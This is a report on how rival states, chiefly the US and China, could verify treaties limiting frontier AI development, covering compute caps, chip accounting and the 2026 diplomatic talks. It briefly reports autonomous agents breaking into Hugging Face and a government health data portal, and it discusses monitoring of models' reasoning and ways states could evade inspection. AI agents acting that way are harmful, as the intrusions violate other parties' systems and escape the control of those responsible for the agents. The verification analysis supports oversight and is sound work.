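# Verifying Treaties on AI Development Without Giving One State an Advantage

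## Why rival states would need to check each other's AI development

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence that a party is keeping an agreement. Monitoring is the part of verification that gathers the evidence. No agreements of this kind exist yet for artificial intelligence. Under one, rival states, chiefly the United States and China, would limit or declare their most powerful AI development, and each would want proof that the other was complying. Researchers have already begun designing ways to supply that proof, partly because some of the tools would take years to build. Much of the difficulty is that the two governments compete over trade and military power, so each will ask whether a verification scheme works and whether it leaves the other side better off.

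### What goes into an AI system, and what shows from outside

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Training* sets the weights. The training program gives the model a piece of data, usually text, compares the model's prediction with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. *Inference* is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write software. Each answer costs little, but a company with millions of users can spend a great deal on inference. The two activities overlap in some newer training methods, which have the model attempt a task many times and then reinforce whatever worked, so much of the training consists of running the model.

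Both activities need AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, is a common standard for comparison. Developers install tens of thousands of these chips in data centers and connect them so that they work as one machine. This processing power, and the chips that supply it, are usually called *compute*. The unit of compute is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation.

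Training a model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, by the common rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token. An H100 chip can perform around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so a cluster of 40,000 would need almost three months. With cooling and other equipment, the cluster would draw roughly 50 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized town.

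The finished model is far smaller. At two bytes per weight, it takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The algorithms are smaller still, and a researcher can carry the important ideas across a border in her head. Training data can be copied as easily as any other file. A state monitoring its rival would have little chance of tracking any of these, but some chance of noticing the building full of chips.

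The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent the UN's own view, sets out the case for focusing on compute more fully. (*Frontier AI* means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of their day.) Frontier training requires compute, and the amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, a roughly millionfold increase. Large clusters are physically conspicuous, and inspectors can measure compute by operations per second, memory or the connections between devices. A government can also withhold chips from someone, which it cannot do with an algorithm that has already leaked. Supply is concentrated, with a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, making approximately 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

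A treaty could limit compute because people can measure it, although it is a stand-in for what the treaty would be meant to regulate. Examining the models directly is harder, since even their developers find many of their properties hard to verify. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these systems, cannot yet reliably establish a model's inner workings to another party's satisfaction.

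This argument seems right about the scale of training but is weaker on almost everything else. Counting chips does not show what they are used for, and the same machines could train a forbidden model, serve a chatbot or simulate proteins. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with less compute, which is a problem for any compute threshold (an amount of computation or hardware above which a rule applies). The board's scientists add that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction, and that smugglers can divert chips before anyone installs them. They report that opinions on whether verification features in the chips themselves could serve rival states range from an optimistic estimate of two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

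The small number of chip suppliers helps a verifier, but it is also a grievance for China, because the United States already restricts which advanced chips Chinese buyers may obtain. The United States uses the easiest input to monitor as leverage against China, so Chinese negotiators will not regard chip monitoring as a neutral technical matter.

### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose that both governments have come to regard the race as dangerous, and that each would honestly rather stop than race. Restraint can still fail, and a small piece of game theory makes it clear why. Let R be the value to a state when both sides restrain themselves, and P its value when both continue. Let T be the value of continuing while the other side holds back, and S the value of holding back alone. If q is the state's confidence that its rival is really holding back, restraint is worth qR + (1 − q)S and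 continuing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. When R is larger than T, so that the state has no wish to cheat, restraint is still the better choice only if

q > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

Suppose a government assigns these invented values to the possible outcomes: 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for continuing alone, 1 for a race, and −8 for falling behind a rival who never stopped. Although it prefers the treaty to every other outcome, it would abandon it unless it was at least 90 percent sure that the other side would comply. The threshold is this high almost entirely because of the −8 for falling behind.

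Whether the −8 is realistic depends on what one thinks advanced AI can do. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) raises the possibility that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could give the state that controls it a decisive and permanent military advantage, though it calls the likelihood unknown. Even without firmly believing this, a government might find it plausible enough to conclude that being the only party to keep the agreement would be the worst mistake it could make.

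The calculation changes if a state gains more by cheating on a compliant rival (T) than by complying as well (R). Assurance no longer helps, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint does better by breaking the rule. Verification then has to deter cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a violation with probability d before the violator benefits, and the discovery sends both states back to racing (P). Cheating stops being worthwhile once d exceeds (T − R)/(T − P). If T, R and P are 5, 3 and 1, that threshold is one half, so inspectors would not have to be infallible. But a detection counts towards d only if it comes within the *breakout time*, the time a violator needs to turn a violation into a meaningful capability.

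No government has such numbers, and the model leaves out third countries, domestic politics and honest mistakes. But it does show that verification has two separate purposes, reassuring states that want to comply and deterring those that do not, and a system could achieve one well and the other badly.

States can especially easily suspect a rival of continuing AI development in secret. A nuclear test produces seismic waves, but a data center running a prohibited training run looks like any other from the outside. Harack places AI close to nuclear arms control in difficulty, as a domain where information about the other side is incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. He also notes that states may want evidence that a rival's civilian AI resources are not serving its military. The existence of those resources can cause this worry even when no state is cheating.

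### How a regime could favor one state

An inspector who comes to count chips will also see how the operator has connected them, how the cooling works, and where the guards stand. Anything a verifier learns beyond whether the rule was kept is *collateral information*. States fear that rivals will use it to exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, as Harack observes, and companies fear exposing the insights behind their competitive advantage. A declaration alone can also give too much away. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information. Even when both sides grant the same access, the side with more secrets worth stealing loses more.

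A state could also gain an advantage by controlling the verification tools. If compliance checks ran on a chip feature designed by one side's companies, the other side would have to trust that it contained no hidden backdoor. The board's scientists therefore call for multilateral auditing of both hardware and software. They also expect that some future mechanisms could enforce a rule as well as report on it. Such a mechanism would be useful against a violator, but it could presumably also halt permitted computations, so a state would think hard before letting its rival's engineers build it.

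One state may also gain more from cheating than the other, even if inspectors are equally good at catching both. A state with a large hidden stock of chips, or with better algorithms for using a small one, gains more from each month of undetected cheating while its rival has slowed down in good faith. Openness also matters, because whistleblower protection, one of the methods the board lists, would plausibly expose more in a country with a free press than in one without.

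Even if every state obeyed a treaty and inspections were perfect and harmless, its limits could leave one side worse off. A freeze keeps the leader ahead, while an equal cap that the follower has yet to reach lets the follower catch up. This is already in dispute. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that frontier development may need "pacing", and in the same essay proposed blocking chip sales to China and preventing the theft of model weights. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Beijing is likely to judge such a proposal on its competitive consequences as well as its safety benefits. Asked about the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten US security, China's Foreign Ministry objected to "threat narratives" and took no position on any particular mechanism. Elbridge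 Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said in December that Washington does not seek China's "strangulation" but does insist on a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific, as quoted in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He was speaking of the region in general, but a government with that aim seems unlikely to sign away a lead in AI.

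States might use AI systems for part of the checking, because a large data center produces far more records than human inspectors can read. But an AI good enough to catch a rival's best engineers hiding something may itself be close to the *transformative AI* that the treaty would restrict, meaning AI powerful enough to change the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did.

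### The diplomatic situation in late 2026

No treaty limits frontier AI. In July 2026 a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* called for tools to pace its development. In September the US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The announced purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither government announced a limit on development or any inspections.

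Even a modest incident channel raises a verification problem. Earlier in the year, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, wondered whether the text defines an "incident" at all. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents,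 and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. On the Chinese side, 玉渊谭天 wanted notification deadlines and a provision for when a party fails to notify, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary that drew on people close to the talks.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and lead American official on the dialogue, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent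 Says*).

This is the closest the two governments have come to a substantive limit, but the agreement is weak. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that it appears in no written statement from the talks. The two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance and have yet to decide which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement also covers only how militaries use AI, not how it is developed. The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, again under the trade mechanism, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported.

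Few observers expect much more soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

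After Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new calls for caution on 30 November, several prominent Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected a slowdown but welcomed cooperation with the United States on safety. DonanımHaber, a Turkish technology site, reported their remarks in *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said at the forum that development comes before everything else. He would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, but not on AI development in general. An outsider would find it much harder to check whether a system could do those things than to check how many chips it took to train.

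## Choosing a rule that can be checked

Before anyone could check a restriction like the one Gao Wen said he would accept, negotiators would have to turn it into a claim that obtainable evidence could confirm or refute.

Suppose negotiators want to slow the race. A ban on building much more powerful models is closer to a rule than that aim, but nobody can measure how powerful a model will be before it exists. The negotiators therefore limit something they can count, and agree that no training run may use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. States could still dispute this limit until the negotiators settle which operations count, whether later training of a finished model belongs to the same run, and who is responsible for a run on chips rented abroad. These questions must be settled before a state can claim that no operator on its territory exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP on any one model this year, and before evidence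 such as a cluster that ran two months longer than its declared jobs required can count against that claim.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, much of which consists of definitions that close loopholes. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Their draft counts operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total, so developers cannot lower the count by changing the number format. It also presumes that any unauthorized development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, which removes the need to prove intent.

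Arms controllers have sometimes narrowed a rule to fit what they could check. Seismologists in 1963 could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so policing a complete test ban would have required on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise considers how to turn governance goals into checkable claims before it discusses methods of verifying them.

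### Warning without restraint

The least demanding rule would let development continue and require only that each side announce it. In War on the Rocks in August 2026, Mark Daley described a hypothetical agreement of this kind between the United States and China. Each country must declare in advance any training run that exceeds a set threshold of computation on chips covered by the agreement. A run above that threshold is illegal only if it is undeclared or unmonitored. National law requires laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly governed secretariat compares selected records with chip inventories and asks for access when the evidence suggests a breach.

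Daley calls this a bargain over warning, and a weaker one than a cap on capabilities. Each side can keep building what it likes and gives up only the chance to surprise the other. A state also needs less assurance to accept it. In the earlier numerical example, a government wanted 90 percent confidence in its rival because restraining itself while its rival did not was worth −8. Giving notice does not put a government behind. If being deceived is worth 0 instead of −8, and the other values stay the same, the required confidence drops to 50 percent.

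The rule hardly makes the inspectors' job easier, though. To establish that a run stayed below the declaration line, they might still need to know how many chips the operator has, how it connects them, how heavily it uses them, and something about the workload. The rule also misses secret clusters and runs that a developer splits among several firms or countries. Even if no one breaks the agreement, better algorithms could produce a surprising model from a run too small to declare. Daley also concedes that a leader who expects a short lead to become a lasting monopoly has little reason to give warning.

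### Capping training and capping hardware

A cap on training compute relies on the same measurement but forbids training runs above a set limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling frontier AI and finds that four specify thresholds. These are the MIRI draft; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which designs a "pause button" for large training runs; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023). All four come from people who want to stop or sharply restrict frontier development, and no government has endorsed any of their thresholds.

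| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Monitors or licenses training above | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of an existing model) | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, prohibition above 10¹⁹ |
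| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, prohibition above 10²⁰ |

The sources differ on how strict the rule in the second row is. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, but Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, later listed it as a prohibition.

The thresholds of these bans differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the lowest and highest amount to different policies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer that has just reached 10²⁶ would need about 17 months to reach 10²⁷, so the higher ban would at first restrain almost nobody. The ban at 10²⁴ would forbid training runs of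 a size that many developers have already completed. By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded that threshold by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues defend the low figure as a margin of safety, and point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made its parties scrap dozens of existing warships.

The higher numbers partly reflect how quickly the field has moved. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a cap of 10²¹ FLOP. Miotti's later plan does not require even a license below 10²⁵ FLOP.

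A hardware cap limits how fast a party can compute rather than how much it computes in total. The table's hardware figures range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 100 to 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. Inspectors can check such a rule by counting the chips and examining the connections between them, without learning what ran on them. The total computation used for training is harder to establish from a visit. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect that inspectors could detect an unauthorized run only with the help of chips that log their own activity.

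A hardware cap also restricts people who are not training anything worrying, and a violator can get around it by linking several small clusters. The MIRI draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job. A separate limit on memory makes it harder to spread a large model over many small sites.

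Someone with few chips can also simply take longer. A short formula connects the two kinds of cap:

time = FLOP / (chips × speed × utilization)

Here *utilization* is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. At the 40 percent assumed earlier, an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, so 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years, whereas 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ in about 29 days. MIRI chose this combination of numbers so that the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could cross the reporting line but would find it impractical to reach the prohibition.

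The time required depends a good deal on the assumptions. MIRI's calculation assumes 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit. That gives 7.3 days and two years for the same 16 chips, and a cautious verifier would plan for these shorter times.

According to the formula, a declared data center with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁵ in under three days, but it would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁷. Verifying a low cap in a country with large data centers therefore requires nearly continuous evidence of what the chips are doing. Under a high cap, inspectors who visited monthly would have several chances to notice a violation in progress.

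### Regulating uses and capabilities directly

Compute is a stand-in for what worries governments, so they may prefer to prohibit the worrying activity directly. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described an understanding on AI in major military actions, which is a rule about use. Other rules about use would forbid running models for biological weapons work or for research that improves AI itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists possible rules, including one about how developers build a system, which would require them to keep a model's written reasoning open to monitoring.

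These rules differ greatly in what a verifier would have to see. Amodo's newsletter post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of verifying that a set of chips is running inference and not training. A verifier might be able to check this general type of computation without reading anyone's data. To enforce a ban on weapons research, the verifier would have to read the requests sent to the model and tell a vaccine project from a weapons project, which even a biologist might find difficult.

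A ban on uses also has to cover far more hardware. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. Once a dangerous model exists, monitors would have to watch every cluster capable of running it. Deleting the model would not end the need for monitoring, because its owner could not prove to a rival that no copy survived. Barnett concludes that governments would find it much easier to restrain training than inference. This seems right for models that are dangerous in themselves, but less clearly right for a rule about military conduct, where the model may be ordinary and the objection is to the task it performs.

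A limit on capabilities comes closest to the real aim. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer such a limit, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. A verifier would therefore have to test the finished model, after the state already has it.

The tests are also unreliable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that changing a test's wording can change the result significantly, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think evaluations can certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. A model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may not be able to either. Righetti wants tests that no policymaker could dismiss,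 such as a randomized trial of whether people without training can make a weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be slow, and rivals would have to agree beforehand on what result counts.

A state that wanted to keep a strong model could also give its rivals a weakened one to test. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification work suggests that the science of evaluation might catch up if an agreement slowed frontier AI development. For now, capability tests look more useful for deciding where to set a compute threshold than for replacing one.

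### Why a fixed threshold decays

The compute needed for a given capability falls as researchers find better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how fast. Among the models that have reached a certain capability, it selects each one that used less compute than all earlier ones, then fits a line through the selected models. The fit requires only three of them, so a single unusual model can shift the estimate considerably.

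*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a larger study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The study found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of roughly 2 to 6. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 a year. The prices that customers pay for a fixed level of performance have fallen by factors of 9 to 900 a year, but part of that decline comes from cheaper hardware and changes in pricing, so those figures are of little use for setting a threshold.

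If the compute needed for a given capability shrinks by a factor g each year, a threshold that starts at F₀ has to fall to F₀/gᵗ after t years to keep blocking that capability. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years if g is 2, and to about 4.6 × 10²², far below the strictest ban in the table, if g is 6. If g is 60, one H100 could train a model with that capability in about a day and a half after three years. Such a pace seems very unlikely to last that long, but if it did, no compute threshold would be worth enforcing.

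Barnett separates two consequences of algorithmic progress. Training runs that the treaty permits become dangerous, so the threshold has to be lowered. Clusters that were too small to monitor also become large enough to matter, so more of them have to be monitored. As an example of the second, 16 chips need five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a violator with those chips does best to wait about a year and a half for better algorithms and then train for eleven months, finishing an equally capable model in under two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a sevenfold saving in compute on its own.

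These calculations assume that everyone benefits equally from better methods, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some of the largest efficiency gains grow with the scale of training, so developers with plenty of compute have benefited more than small ones. If that is right, a cheater with a few hidden chips gains less from each year of progress than the average suggests, and the large training runs that a treaty still allows are the bigger worry. The finding depends partly on extrapolating from smaller experiments, so negotiators should not rely on it to set the limit below which compute goes unmonitored.

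### What training compute no longer captures

Training compute was a good proxy when developers spent nearly all of it on one long run that trained a model to predict text. The total is harder to define with reinforcement learning, a newer kind of training in which a model learns from its own repeated attempts at a task. If a treaty counts only the computation used to adjust the model's weights, it leaves out a large part of the total. If it also counts the computation used to generate the attempts, a verifier has to distinguish them from answers the same model is giving to customers.

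Current reasoning models do better on hard problems when they run for longer, so a developer held below a training cap could also use more inference to recover some of the performance it lost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that training a model with 10 to 100 times more compute can cut its inference costs about tenfold. This suggests that a capped developer might make up for the missing training by spending about ten times as much on each answer, though it is uncertain how far this tradeoff extends. Barnett observes that if a dangerous amount of inference needs a large cluster, monitors may already be watching that cluster.

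The MIRI draft addresses part of the problem by including reinforcement learning in its definition of training and by capping further training of older models at 10²³ FLOP. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre uses a broader definition. He also counts the computation used to prepare the training data, including the computation behind any AI that generated some of it, and stops only where a human has significantly changed the input. This definition follows capability more closely, since it would catch a developer who trains a small model on the outputs of a huge one. But it is much harder to check, because a verifier would need a trustworthy history of every dataset, and the two sides could repeatedly dispute what counts as a significant change.

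### Moving the number

Most proposals respond to a threshold's decay by letting someone revise it. Miotti and Wasil wanted states to review it at least once a year, while other researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues would do so as often as every couple of months. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel adjust the threshold when a model matches an earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. Tests too unreliable to certify one model as safe could still serve this purpose, provided the panel leaves a margin for error. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's council, initially the United States and China, approves it.

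The argument for revising the threshold is that a fixed one will eventually permit what the parties signed the treaty to prevent. But there are serious objections. Each reduction brings more facilities and owners under the rule, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail before other parts of the regime do. A panel revising the threshold also needs evidence of how efficient the newest methods are, which companies guard closely. A state could keep its best algorithms secret so that the panel left the threshold too high, and then legally train models that its rival could not match.

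The consent requirement could also favor one side. The MIRI draft lets either power block a lasting change, so a threshold that has become too generous stays in place if one side benefits from it. The side with the better algorithms would have the most reason to object to lowering it. Negotiators could instead write in a yearly reduction that continues unless both governments agree to suspend it. Each state would know the future limits when it signed, and neither would need to disclose its methods to justify the next reduction. But negotiators would have to guess the rate, and a schedule based on a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would be eight times too generous after three years if the true improvement were sixfold.

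A treaty could also set its threshold well below the level that seems dangerous. Each factor of ten in margin adds about two years of protection if computing requirements fall threefold a year, and about 15 months if they fall sixfold. However, the lower threshold would ban many harmless models from the first day. Scher and colleagues would slow the fall in requirements by restricting research on more capable general AI, and they would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But inspectors would again have to look for ideas, which is the difficulty that led negotiators to count chips.

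## Counting and locating AI chips

Unlike ideas, AI chips can be counted, and they all come from a small number of factories. For that reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put more trust in tracking chips from manufacture than in searching for secret data centers. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a forbidden project may not need a conspicuous building, but it will still need the chips. A verifier would locate every AI chip on a starting date and then account for each one until its owner scraps it.

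### From the factory to the scrapyard

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC uses them to make most advanced AI chips. It also dominates packaging, the step that mounts the processor beside stacks of very fast memory on a shared base (TSMC calls its process CoWoS). Three companies make this *high-bandwidth memory*: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten think the industry is concentrated enough to make monitoring every new chip feasible. If monitoring failed, governments could halt production altogether, because they would have few plants to close.

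Counting starts with the wafer, a disc of silicon with room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's. A plant logs every wafer it starts, but it keeps its *yield*, the share of processors that work, as a commercial secret. It could therefore divert processors by understating its yield. If a plant runs 10,000 wafers and reports a yield of 60 percent when the true figure is 65, it has 30,000 working processors that appear in no record.

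Inspectors can make a second count at the packaging stage. An H100 uses five working stacks of memory, so those 30,000 processors would need 150,000 stacks, and the cheat would have to get a memory maker and a packaging plant to falsify their books to match. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, already estimates how much of the world's advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity goes into chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Inspectors with access to the plants could use real figures instead.

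A finished chip has a serial number and, in recent models, a secret cryptographic key inside the hardware. To check the chip's identity, a process called *attestation*, a verifier sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key recorded at the factory. A treaty registry could sensibly start here, with one entry per chip giving its serial number, public key, owner and declared site.

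The records get worse once a chip is resold. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through distributors, who usually sell to resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). There are a few big distributors but many small resellers around the world. Auditors could take a random sample of chips and follow each through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse receipts to its final facility. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, because sellers can forge papers and buyers can hide behind shell companies. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, some manufacturers used to have employees watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination, but that is expensive and hard to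 do for millions of chips. A treaty could shorten the chain by requiring manufacturers to ship only to registered sites.

A chip in transit has no power and cannot perform attestation, so the verifier depends on seals and tracking devices. US authorities have secretly put location trackers in shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). When the chips arrive, inspectors can check their serial numbers against the registry and, once the chips are installed, verify them through attestation.

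Disposal needs an inspection too. An owner who could write off chips as broken without showing them to anyone could steadily divert working chips to a hidden cluster. Inspectors would have to collect the broken chips or watch their destruction before closing their entries.

### Chips made in China

Chinese chip designers, especially Huawei, increasingly rely on domestic factories, whose output would not appear in TSMC's records. The quantities are still small. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Huawei shipped chips with the computing power of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, about 3 percent of the total for the suppliers compared, while Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and falling,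 although Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* estimated that Huawei's large site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site.

Chinese production therefore hardly changes the world total, but it matters a great deal to a verifier. In three months, Huawei produces more computing power, measured by its chips' rated speed, than the 100,000 H100-equivalents in the world's largest data center in September 2024. If inspectors could count chips in Taiwan but not in China, the United States would have to trust China about that much new computing power every three months. Outside estimates are a poor substitute for inspection. Epoch AI combines third-party analysts' figures for Huawei, and for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, it uses revenue and the unit counts in an annual report.

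Chinese chip output has probably risen during 2026, and American policy seems unlikely to reverse this. Tang and Tran write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China did not appear to alter China's push for its own chips, and Nvidia has since stopped those sales. However, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such a plant would be too large and complex to hide. The buildings that inspectors would need to enter are known, so the obstacle is getting China's consent.

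### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors compare what a plant should hold with what it does hold, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". The same sum works for chips:

unaccounted for = opening stock + production − losses − declared stock

For a single country, imports count with production and exports with losses.

Epoch AI has the nearest thing to a world inventory of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its figures as 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them, but the unit is H100-equivalents, which measure computing capacity rather than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, from June 2026, compares 5.2 million operational H100-equivalents with the same 20.2 million to show that its data covered 26 percent of the world's computing capacity on 31 March.

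AI chips differ widely in computing power. In Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100 chips are equivalent to 46,554 H100s, and one of Google's TPUv7 chips is equivalent to about 2.3. A shortfall of 200,000 H100-equivalents could therefore be about 87,000 TPUv7s or more than 600,000 A100s. Inspectors would have to account for each chip model separately, and convert to H100-equivalents only to judge how much a shortfall matters.

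If the owners Epoch can name were the only ones to declare their stock, the balance would look like this, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated world stock | 20.2 |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 |
| Chinese companies, not individually named | 1.12 |
| Other owners | 3.36 |

About 22 percent of the world's AI compute would be unaccounted for even if no one cheated. Most of it could be traced. The last row includes many smaller companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to reduce the untraceable part to on the order of a million.

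The 20.2 million figure is an estimate, which Epoch AI derives mainly from vendors' revenue, estimated prices and analysts' reports. For Google's own chips, its central estimate is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million, a range equal to 7 percent of the world's stock. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the estimates leave out vendors' unsold inventory and count a chip as delivered when it reaches the vendor's immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. They do not establish where the chips are. Epoch's separate survey of data centers covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute.

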